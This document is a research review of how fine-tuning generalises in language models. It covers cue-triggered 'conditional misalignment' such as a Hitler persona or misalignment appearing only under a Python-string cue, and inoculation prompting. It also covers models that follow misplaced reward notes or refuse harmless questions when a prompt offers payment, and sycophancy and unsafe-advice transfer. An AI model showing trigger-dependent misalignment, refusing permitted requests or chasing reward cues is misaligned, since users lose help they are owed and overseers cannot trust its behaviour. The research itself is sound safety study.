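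LoRA creates another difficulty, because a penalty can shrink only the matrices that training adds. Shrinking them would return the model to its original behavior of following the flag. Some other effect of the training updates would have to take the penalty's place.

Reading the flag is only one of many abilities the model doesn't need during training. Xu and colleagues point out that regularization does not explain why this ability should decay faster than the others. Another reader gave the example of a model trained on history facts written in capitals. If the regularization penalty erodes whatever is unused, it is not obvious why the model should start writing everything in capitals before it forgets the science it knows.

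### "Saving work" and lowering the loss

The second explanation is a rule of thumb that the researchers call "saving work". If the tag in every prompt specifies English, always using English is simpler than checking the tag. If the tag varies, the model has to check it anyway, and following it when it specifies a new language takes little extra work. This explains flags and varied values well.

This explanation works much less well in other cases. Always speaking Spanish should save as much work as always speaking English, and always mentioning elephants as much as always mentioning plants. The researchers also tried to make the unwanted alternative more prominent during training by adding hints that other prompts might ask for a different style. They expected the model to learn to suppress the alternative, but the hints made no difference under the original criteria and helped slightly at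 most under the stricter ones.

"Saving work" is also hard to define. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's responses rewards a model for predicting their exact words, rather than for giving any answer in English. Nobody knows how to tell in advance whether ignoring the tag makes those words easier to predict.

The third explanation replaces "work" with something measurable, the untrained model's loss on the training responses. If a simple change to the prompt, such as deleting the instruction about language, lowers that loss, training may teach the model to act as though someone had made that change to every similar prompt. For example, a model told not to write in capitals may occasionally do so because the instruction mentions them. Ignoring the instruction would then improve its predictions of the training responses, and the model could also learn to ignore instructions that ask for capitals.

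Transfer occurs even in self-distillation, where lower loss can't explain it. A model that trains on samples of its own responses already assigns them the right probabilities, so on average no change to the prompt can lower its loss. Xu and colleagues also found no strong correlation between the shape of the loss curves and transfer. Lower loss could still contribute to transfer when the responses come from another model, and measuring the reduction in loss before training would give a testable prediction for each setting.

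Their best guess is that no short general theory exists, because small wording changes can determine whether a setting transfers. Flags are the clearest regularity they found. They advise researchers whose training and test prompts differ by only a few tokens to try paraphrases too, since they may otherwise be studying a case where transfer is unusually easy.

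## Behaviors that appear only when a cue is present

Fine-tuning can make a behavior appear only when the prompt contains a few particular words, whereas in the language-tag experiment it made a model ignore part of its prompt. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. When they asked the models their names using the system prompt from training, nearly every response named Hitler. Without that system prompt, seven of the ten models named him in at most 1% of responses.

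An average score over prompts with and without the cue doesn't describe the model's behavior on either kind of prompt. A model that shows the behavior only when the cue is present, and always does so then, scores 50% on a test where half the prompts contain the cue and 0% on a test where none do. The two tests can use the same questions and differ only in the surrounding text.

### Misalignment that returns with a cue

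Dubiński and colleagues examined several ways of preventing emergent misalignment. Developers can mix harmless data into the harmful training data, train on harmless data afterwards, or change the training prompts so that the harmful answers seem acceptable, as inoculation prompting does. All of these looked successful or nearly successful on a standard set of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck.

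Dubiński and colleagues then added cues from the training data to the questions. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. They call this conditional misalignment.

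| Training | Cue in the test prompt | Rate without the cue | Rate with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes (GPT-4o) | A fishing or sea theme | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat (GPT-4o) | A request to format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture (GPT-4.1) | The same request | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
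| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats (GPT-4o) | The same request | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | A note that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The cue triggers broad misalignment. A model that learned from insecure code also gives harmful advice and endorses extreme views when the prompt asks for a Python string. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lowers the loss in two ways, by shifting the model's behavior everywhere and by teaching it tendencies tied to features such as code templates. Harmless chat data counteract the general shift, but they contain few code templates, so they have little effect on the tendencies tied to those templates. In the flag settings, models stopped using a value that never changed during training. Here, by contrast, the training data contain both code and chat, and a model that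 distinguishes them predicts the responses better.

Most of the cued rates are well below 100%, and some are very small. The 0.41% came from only two of the eight questions, and GPT-4o showed almost no effect (0.3%) in the teaching experiment where GPT-4.1 reached 7.1%. The rates also change gradually. As the share of insecure code rose from 20% to 90%, the average rate under the Python cue rose from 22.3% to 25.0% in GPT-4o and from 31.2% to 43.3% in GPT-4.1. Individual questions were less regular. On some, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share, and on others it appeared abruptly past a threshold. The researchers trained six models at each of three shares to check that the peaks were not noise.

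### How closely a prompt has to match

The Hitler experiment used the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in training. The persona also appeared with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even with "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied greatly between training runs. When told to be funny, some models never named Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training prompt, the persona appeared only with close paraphrases of that prompt.

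*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result for models whose training prompts contained a special "quarantine" token. The models often still gave misaligned answers when the prompt was negated or the token was replaced with English synonyms, and the strength of the effect again varied widely across seeds.

A prompt's wording is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will act as a cue. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a better predictor in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on bad advice under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The smaller model's misalignment rate was 1.2% with no system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt. Because that prompt explicitly describes the model as malicious, it might have caused some of the increase even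 without the fine-tuning. Less direct prompts, such as one about risky advice, also raised the rate.

For each test prompt, Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network just before it starts to respond. They then measured how similar that state was to the average hidden state on the training prompts. The more similar it was, the more misaligned the answers tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. The correlations were weaker, at 0.67 and 0.51, when they compared the text of the prompts instead. A rank correlation uses only the order of the prompts, so the rate of misaligned answers might rise evenly with similarity or jump among the closest matches. The result is also only correlational, as they acknowledge.

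### An annotation that decides the answer

A cue can determine a model's behavior even when the training data are harmless. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with correct answers. The training prompts marked the right option "(Reward: 5)" and every wrong option "(Reward: 0)". When Jia and Wu moved the 5 to a wrong option at test time, the models chose that option on 97–100% of questions. Models trained without the notes chose it on 12–16%.

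A standard accuracy test would miss this behavior, because the models still answered 72–78% of the questions correctly without the notes. Telling two of the models to ignore the notes barely helped. Qwen3 still followed the misplaced note on 97.0% of questions, and Gemma on all of them.

Jia and Wu also varied how reliable the note was during training. On a science test, Qwen3 followed misplaced notes 5.3% of the time after training with notes that were right half the time, and 94.6% after training with notes that were always right. A finer series on math questions showed a steep but continuous rise in cue-following, not the switch that the two science results alone would suggest. The halfway point came at a reliability of 86–94%, and going from 10% to 90% cue-following took an increase in reliability of 14 to 27 percentage points.

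Those halfway points are close to the 81–87% accuracy that the models reached without notes after training at the lowest reliability. Perhaps a model starts to rely on the note once the note is right more often than its own answers. Jia and Wu propose instead that following the note may be an easier rule to learn than solving the problem, but they did not measure how complex either rule is.

### Refusals and unfamiliar cue words

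In an exploratory experiment, Jia and Wu moved the cue to the system prompt. They trained the models on ordinary helpful answers under a system prompt that offered "5 reward" for completing the request appropriately. Other versions offered "points" or the invented word "florps". At test time, the system prompt offered the same kind of reward for politely declining, and the user asked something harmless, such as what color the sky is on a clear day. They trained the control models on the same kind of answers without offering a reward.

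| Payment offered in training | Qwen3 | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Reward" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Points" | 100% | 100% | 94.0% |
| "Florps" | 100% | 100% | 79.3% |

*Refusals of harmless questions when the system prompt offered payment for refusing; 200 questions, three seeds.*

None of the training examples rewarded a refusal. They fit both "answer the user" and "do whatever earns the payment", and at test time the models almost always followed the second rule. But the experiment did not include the original models, which might already refuse when a system prompt offers a reward for refusing. If so, training with the offer only preserved that tendency, while training without the offer removed it.

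The Llama results are in the order we would expect if less familiar words were weaker cues. But three words in one model are little evidence, and Qwen3 and Gemma could not show such a trend because they refused every time. In a smaller pilot with 30 questions and one seed, Llama's refusal rate for "florps" was 40.0% after one pass through the training data, 93.3% after two (the same as for "points") and 73.3% after three.

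Each word in the table had its own fine-tuned models, so the table also doesn't show what happens as the cue becomes less like the one in training. Jia and Wu tested this separately with the multiple-choice notes, using one Qwen3 model trained on "Reward" and changing only the word in the test prompts. The model followed the misplaced note on 97.0% of questions with "Reward", 96.0% with "points", 92.7% with "score", 80.7% with "Florp", 54.7% with "Temperature" and 23.3% with "Cost".

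The effect weakens by degrees, but familiarity cannot be the reason, since an invented word worked better than "Temperature". Closeness in meaning to "reward" fits this list better, but it isn't a general rule. The ranking of the words changed with the model and the prompt format, and in another test Gemma followed "temperature" on 95.3% of questions. The intermediate rates come from greedy decoding, so 54.7% means the model followed the note on 164 of the 300 questions and not on the others.

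### Several policies in one model

*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, proposes a general explanation of such behavior, in which a model can hold several policies at once and training may change which one it expresses without changing the policies themselves. A policy here is a complete way of responding, such as "answer questions marked A and refuse questions marked B".

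Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, write the idea as

π(y|x) = Σᵢ wᵢπᵢ(y|x),

where πᵢ(y|x) is the probability that policy i gives response y to prompt x, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Suppose training changes only the weights, which come from a softmax over adjustable scores. If two policies earn average rewards r₁ and r₂ on the training prompts, gradient ascent changes w₁ at the rate 2w₁²w₂²(r₁ − r₂). The weight moves smoothly, and fastest when both policies are equally likely. Given enough training, the policy with the higher reward takes over almost completely.

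Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model on examples of two policies. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions marked "Distribution: A" and refuses those marked "Distribution: B", while "Bob" does the opposite. Each response begins with the policy's name, and after fine-tuning the model used each name about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions marked A, rewarding only correct answers. By the end of this training, the model used Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions marked A and fell from 40% to zero on questions marked B, even though the questions were identical apart from the mark.

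Alice's share doubled but accuracy on A did not, because the researchers measured accuracy with greedy decoding, which exaggerated small initial imbalances between the two policies. In preliminary runs with ordinary sampling, accuracy on A rose from 30% to 60%.

The conditional-policy account predicts the fall to zero on B, because more weight for Alice means less for Bob. If the model instead had a single graded tendency to answer multiple-choice questions, practice on A should have strengthened it on B or left it unchanged. The account also implies that reweighting the policies cannot produce a behavior that none of them contains. In another experiment, every policy answered questions up to some year and refused later ones, and none answered questions marked 2027. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 moved the cutoff forward each time, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero.

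Under the conditional-policy account, a 50% rate means that half the responses come entirely from one policy and half from the other, so traits of the same policy should appear together in the same response. A single tendency of medium strength could instead produce many mildly affected responses.

Barzdukas and colleagues installed the policies deliberately, so their experiments show that this kind of failure can happen but don't show that ordinary fine-tuning causes it. The pattern held in models of up to 27 billion parameters and when the two groups contained different kinds of questions. It was less clear when the policies differed by the language of the model's reasoning instead of by a name.

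Dubiński and colleagues found broad misalignment that appears only when a narrow cue is present, which looks like a separate policy. Kwon and colleagues found intermediate rates, which the formula could explain only if its weights depended on the prompt, and it does not allow for that. If it did, the account could fit almost any set of average rates. Researchers could then distinguish it from a single tendency that some prompts strengthen only by examining what individual responses contain.

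### Does inoculation prompting only tie the behavior to a prompt?

The same issue affects the interpretation of inoculation prompting, which two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* introduced at about the same time (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, under the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without that prompt, the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. Both papers give similar explanations, in which the prompt already makes the unwanted trait likely, so the training responses put little pressure on the model to adopt it in general.

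A less favorable explanation is that the model learns the trait in full but ties it to the training prompt, which Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke call "conditionalization" in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*. Under either explanation, the trait would be rare in a test without the prompt. To look for conditionalization, they trained models under fixed prompts unrelated to the trait, such as a statement that honey never spoils. These prompts do not ask for the trait, so they should not inoculate against it. In a few experiments, they still had much of the effect of a real inoculation prompt, and sometimes all of it. The loss of wanted traits under fixed inoculation prompts also suggests conditionalization.

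A comment in a discussion thread started by Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, describes a similar result by Alex Cloud, in which a random string suppressed misalignment about as well as an inoculation prompt. With the inoculation prompt present, the model was more misaligned than if it had been trained on the same data without one. The Hitler persona followed this pattern, appearing nearly 100% of the time under the training prompt but 31% of the time in models trained without that prompt.

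Other evidence shows that the prompt's content matters. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled a working inoculation prompt against insecure code but did not mention the errors. Neither the placebo nor a meaningless trigger string prevented emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant changes to the training prompts had a much smaller effect than requests for the unwanted behavior. Across their experiments, prompts that drew out more of the behavior before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, although the correlation was noisy.

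*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (ICML 2026) has the most direct evidence against the view that an inoculation prompt only switches the behavior on and off. In three models, strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that asked for the trait did better than placebos. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time, when there should have been none if the prompt were only a switch.

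Tan and colleagues also found that inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, although they were no longer broadly misaligned. Simple conditionalization should have suppressed both the insecure code and the misalignment. A reply in the comments on the conditionalization post suggests that tying behavior to a prompt may weaken indirect effects of training, such as broad misalignment, before it weakens the task in the training data, and proposes an experiment to test this.

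The two explanations are compatible, and Riché and Warncke do not claim conditionalization explains everything. They think inoculation prompting mostly works as intended when it works well, but they could not determine how much of the effect comes from each source. The balance seems to differ between experiments.

Some changes to training reduce the dependence on the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the inoculation prompt, 21.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned if the training responses came from another model, and 11.6% if they were its own. In a separate experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training responses also reduced the dependence. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that these differences partly explain why Anthropic has reported large reductions in misalignment from inoculation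 prompting, which it uses in reinforcement learning on a model's own reasoning and answers.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) pair the 5% of training examples that show only the wanted trait with varied ordinary prompts, and repeat them until they make up a quarter of training. The remaining examples keep the inoculation prompt. Averaged over six pairs of traits, this left less of the unwanted trait and more of the wanted one under ordinary prompts than standard inoculation did.

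The unwanted trait still appeared when the inoculation prompt was present. To weaken it there, the researchers replaced up to half of the bad responses under that prompt with good ones. The trait declined roughly in proportion to the share replaced, while its average level under other prompts stayed low. A cue-dependent behavior can therefore have intermediate strength even when the cue is present.

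## Facts and opinions: whether the effect fades with distance from the training data

A model that learns a political opinion about taxes may lean the same way on criminal justice, and slightly on vacation plans. But a model that learns the fact that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film may be unable to name her when asked who directed it.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a study from an ICML 2026 workshop, tested both kinds of learning. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on liberal or conservative conversations, then gave them direct political questions, questions about broader worldview and a task that measures gender bias. The political shift shrank as the questions got further in meaning from the conversations, but it still affected the gender-bias task.

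The other experiment used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that all treat a claim as true. The documents covered factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Training on them changed the sentiment of the model's answers to directly related questions, but not its answers to loosely related ones or its behavior on other tasks.

These results suggest that the effect of training on opinions fades gradually as questions get further from the training data, while the effect of training on facts stops abruptly. However, the opinions were taught through conversations and the facts through documents, so the format could explain some of the difference. The questions were also split into only two groups, directly related and loosely related, which is too few to tell a sudden stop from a steep decline.

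### How far a trained opinion reaches

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, measured how opinions learned in fine-tuning spread across many topics. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either left-leaning or right-leaning answers, written in dry academic prose that never mentioned parties or politicians. A judge model then scored the political lean of the fine-tuned models' answers on other subjects, using a scale from 0 to 1. Answers shifted left by an average of 0.168 after left-leaning training and right by an average of 0.186 after right-leaning training.

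The largest shifts were on ideological topics, but the effect extended to everyday ones such as food choices. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. The effect seems to decline gradually as topics get further from economics, although the researchers chose the topics by hand to vary in that distance.

Their food-safety experiment shows no such decline. One model learned accurate answers written in the voice of a wellness magazine, and another learned pseudoscience. The judge scored their answers from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous).

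| Subject of the test questions | Original model | After accurate answers in a wellness style | After pseudoscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Weather | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Architecture | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Control questions | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.93 |

In the wellness-style model, architecture moved slightly more than health (0.53 against 0.48), whereas health should have moved more if distance from food safety determined the effect. The pseudoscience model's transfer across domains was close to complete. It scored at least 0.93 in every category, which leaves almost no room for the effect to fade with distance. It also lost 16.2 percentage points on a test of grade-school math, so the training had damaged it more generally.

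A decline can also level off well above zero. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each training set expressed one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or lovable. A questionnaire offered six replies to each situation, one for each belief, and the researchers recorded which reply the model assigned the highest probability. On kinds of questions absent from training, the share of replies that matched the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points from 16.7%, depending on the model.

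Wu and colleagues compared these shifts in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with how closely the matching reply resembled the training text, relative to the other five replies. The model's preference shifted by 39 points on the third of questions with the highest relative similarity and by 15 points on the third with the lowest, but similarity explained only 6.5% of the variation in the size of the shift.

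Work on individual neurons suggests one reason why an effect might fade without disappearing. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) distinguishes neurons that affect political stance on many topics from neurons specific to one topic. If fine-tuning changes both kinds, both would affect the model's stance on topics related to the training data, but only the general neurons would affect its stance on distant political topics.

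### Facts that work in only one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known failure of a trained fact to transfer. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about fictitious people, with 30 paraphrases of each. Some facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. The researchers then asked the model about each fact in both directions.

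| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These figures come from greedy decoding, which could hide a small improvement, but Berglund and colleagues also checked the model's probabilities for the facts that put the name first. Given the description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data, so they detected no partial transfer.

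Larger datasets, other models and training examples that stated other facts in both orders did not help either. In a test with real celebrities, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. This result is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

A model's inability to answer a reversed question counts as a failure only if the reversal is valid. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B in "A is B" does not always preserve the meaning. For example, "eagles are birds" does not imply that birds are eagles. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by writing descriptions that each applied to only one person.

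### Restoring the reverse direction

Models can reverse a fact easily when it is in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset with placing the same dataset in the model's prompt.

One dataset contained 3,600 examples based on the fictitious celebrities. At test time, the researchers gave the model a description and compared the probabilities of four names, one of them correct. The model scored nearly 100% with the dataset in its prompt and close to zero after ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model scored below the 25% expected from guessing because it always favored names that had followed a description in training. Its score therefore reflects a strong bias toward the wrong names as well as a failure to retrieve the right one.

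Lampinen and colleagues then had a language model expand the training data before fine-tuning. In the simpler version, the model received one sentence at a time and rephrased and reversed it. From "trillips are taller than zax", for example, it could infer that zax are shorter than trillips. In the broader version, it received the whole dataset and one document, and wrote down what followed from combining them. Fine-tuning on the expanded data brought accuracy on the celebrity reversals close to the level reached with the dataset in the prompt.

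Another model has already worked out the reversals in the added sentences, so the fine-tuned model doesn't have to. The fact appears in training in the order that the test requires. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) had earlier taken a more mechanical approach in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

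Ordinary fine-tuning did better when the facts were part of a larger structure. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the real nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, and described the hierarchy in 2,200 short documents. After training on these documents alone, the model answered reversed questions better than chance, though still worse than with expanded data. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts gave the model another way to reach the answer. If a model has read both "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings", the second sentence links eagles to birds in the needed direction, at least by association.

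### Why an opinion spreads more easily

An opinion question usually has several plausible answers, and training can make one side slightly more probable on many questions at once. A factual question may have one right answer among thousands of names, and the model has to produce it from the particular words in the question. Learning to produce B after A helps little with producing A after B.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether the missing practice explains the failure. They hid parts of each fact and trained models to restore them. When the hidden parts sometimes included the name that the reversed question would ask for, a four-billion-parameter Gemma model correctly answered 45.0% of reversed celebrity questions and 16.7% of reversed comparisons between nonsense words. When the hidden parts never included that name, it answered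 none correctly. In the successful models, the internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, as though the model had stored two separate facts.

The 45.0% and 16.7% are averages over sets of questions, so each single fact could still be either retrievable or not.

Wu and colleagues' results also fit this account. On factual questions that the models could answer correctly, those that had learned reactions based on the belief that they were incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those that had learned the opposite belief. A general tendency can thus keep a model from stating a fact it has learned, though it can't supply a name the model doesn't know.

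But the division between facts and opinions is too simple. The documents about factory farming did change the sentiment of directly related answers, presumably because a claim about harm to animals also favors an attitude. The effect seems to depend more on whether the question asks for a general attitude or a specific item than on whether the training data state a fact or an opinion.

The format of the training data also affects generalization. Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences either as the model's own replies or as examples on a therapy worksheet. The eight-billion-parameter Llama model learned the sentences about equally well in both formats, but the shift on untrained kinds of questions was 22.0 points with replies and 11.2 with worksheets. The workshop study's comparison of conversations with documents may therefore overstate the difference between opinions and facts.

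Even small changes to the documents can affect how far a fact spreads. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), models stated implanted facts when asked directly but often failed to use them in other tasks. The standard method puts a tag before each document and mixes in ordinary text to keep models from mentioning the fact where it is irrelevant. The researchers dropped both because they believed the tag had become a cue whose absence partly suppressed the fact.

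Training that spreads a false belief to related questions can also change beliefs that should stay the same. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes a three-billion-parameter model that consistently extended a false belief to related questions but also changed control beliefs. An eight-billion-parameter model left the controls mostly intact but extended the false belief less reliably.

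### What counts as distance

The reversal failure would be very surprising if distance meant only difference in subject or wording. "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" is about the same film as the training sentence and repeats most of its words, yet no transfer occurs, while some occurs between economics and food choices, which have much less in common.

Researchers often measure how far apart two texts are in meaning by converting each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculating the angle between the two lists. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) compared this measure with independent judgments of 200 pairs of texts and found strong agreement. But *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) cautions that shared words and formatting also affect embeddings. A reversed question may therefore appear very close to its training sentence.

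Another possibility is to compare how the model would have to change in order to learn each answer. Suppose a model gives one number f(x) for an input x, and let g(x) be its gradient, the direction in which the weights must move to raise that number. A small training step on input a, with learning rate η and error r, changes the weights by −η·r·g(a). The output for another input b then changes by approximately

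−η·r·(g(a) · g(b)).

The change is large when the two gradients point in similar directions and zero when they are perpendicular, even if the inputs look similar. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* for models fine-tuned on a few examples. In their experiments on linear and simple nonlinear models, overlap between gradients, not distance between inputs, predicted where unintended changes would occur. This might explain why a reversed fact behaves as though it were far from the training data, but they did not test this on reversals in language models.

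Two tests can also differ in more than one way at once, such as in topic and format. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), researchers trained a model to match the way people answer multiple-choice surveys. Training on one topic brought the model's survey answers closer to people's on almost every other topic, but had no discernible effect on its free-form answers.

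Changing the distance measure can make a gradual decline look like a sudden drop. Suppose five groups of questions show a behavior at rates of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. If one measure puts them at distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the rate falls evenly. If another puts them at 0.10, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.90, the rate falls from 70% to 30% over a distance of only 0.04, which looks almost like a vertical drop on a graph. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so the intermediate rates are better evidence of graded transfer than the shape of the curve.

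Whether the effect seems to fade or stop also depends on how it is measured. When Graham and colleagues mixed general-purpose data into the right-leaning economics training, only two of ten topics still showed a statistically significant shift. The other eight may have shifted by amounts too small to detect, but counting only significant topics makes the effect seem to stop before reaching them. An average lean can also miss a change entirely. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to prefer coastal teams and another to prefer Southern teams. Both models' political answers changed substantially, but usually in similar ways and with no clear liberal or conservative direction.

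Researchers can avoid choosing a measure of distance by comparing behavior rates in two domains directly, as Mukherjee and colleagues do.

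## Unsafe advice and sycophancy: a smooth relation between domains

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned models either to give unsafe advice or to agree too readily with users on one subject, then measured how often the behavior appeared on other subjects. The rates on the trained subject and on other subjects rose together along a smooth curve, and five quite different models followed roughly the same curve for a given pair of subjects. A developer who knows the curve for medical and do-it-yourself advice can estimate how often a model will give unsafe do-it-yourself advice from how often it gives unsafe medical advice.

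### Models, behaviors and scoring

The five models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, were Llama-3, OLMo-3, Falcon Mamba and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Falcon Mamba is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text. The other four are transformers, the usual design for language models.

For unsafe advice, the researchers trained models on questions about either medicine or extreme sports. One training answer tells a new skateboarder to start with stair sets and skip the protective gear. The researchers tested each model on both subjects and on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social advice, which gives ten pairs of a training subject and a different test subject. For sycophancy, or excessive agreement, they trained models on either legal or medical questions and tested each on both subjects and on finance, security and sports, which gives eight more pairs. In one legal example,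 the user proposes to answer a cease-and-desist letter by sending over all the company's confidential information, and the model calls this the best course of action.

Full-model fine-tuning changed every layer of the model, either directly or through LoRA, while other runs changed only a few layers. The researchers varied the learning rate over six orders of magnitude to get models that had learned the behavior to different degrees. For the larger Qwen model, they also varied the amount of data, the number of passes through it, the batch size and the weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. All full-parameter runs used the same seed.

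A judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, labeled each response as showing the behavior, not showing it, or degenerate (incoherent or severely repetitive). Mukherjee and colleagues discarded an evaluation if at least 25% of responses were degenerate. The test sets ranged from 85 prompts for social advice to 396 for DIY.

### The probit line

The method comes from image classification. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 models on familiar kinds of images and on images from a different source. A model's accuracy on the familiar images often predicted its accuracy on the others almost exactly. For a standard set of small images and a later re-creation of it, a single line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models (R² = 0.997).

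The points fit a straight line best after a probit transformation. The probit of a rate is the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line relating two rates can predict impossible values. The probit scale has no such limits, and it stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 60% is 0.25 on this scale, while a rise from 89% to 99% is 1.10.

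Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the same kind of line to behavior rates:

probit(out-of-domain rate) = a + b × probit(in-domain rate).

The intercept a determines the out-of-domain rate when the in-domain rate is 50%, because the probit of 50% is zero. An intercept of 0 gives 50%, and −0.5 gives 31%. The slope b is how much the out-of-domain probit rises when the in-domain probit rises by 1. If a is 0 and b is 1, the two rates are always equal. If b is 0, the out-of-domain rate stays the same however strongly the model learns the behavior in-domain.

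Each pair of subjects has its own a and b. Because the probits of 0% and 100% are infinite, the researchers replaced each observed rate k/n with (k + 0.5)/(n + 1). A model that gives no unsafe answers to 256 prompts then gets a rate of 0.2%.

### How well the line fits and predicts

When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each model separately, the median R² was 0.93 for unsafe advice and 0.97 for sycophancy. They then pooled the five models, and R² was at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs in their main comparison (the ten unsafe pairs and the four sycophancy pairs with legal training).

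A high R² does not by itself show that transfer between domains is graded. If half the runs had rates near 0% in both domains and the other half had rates near 100% in both, a line through the two groups would also have a high R². But intermediate rates do occur. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a smaller Qwen2.5 model on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. On 168 prompts about other subjects, the three models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

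Mukherjee and colleagues also tested prediction, which is harder than fitting. They fitted each line to four of the models and used it to predict the fifth model's out-of-domain rates from its in-domain rates. Here, an R² of 0 means that the prediction is no better than the fifth model's own average, and a negative value means that it is worse. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. Seven of the 50 tests with unsafe advice gave negative values, but none of the 40 with sycophancy did.

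Converted back to rates, the typical prediction error was about 10 percentage points for both unsafe advice and sycophancy. The R² values, 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, make the unsafe-advice predictions look much less accurate than they were. R² compares errors with the spread of the results, so the same error lowers it more when a model's out-of-domain rates vary little. The lowest R², −6.81, came from predicting OLMo's unsafe cooking advice after training on sports, where the typical error was 14 points.

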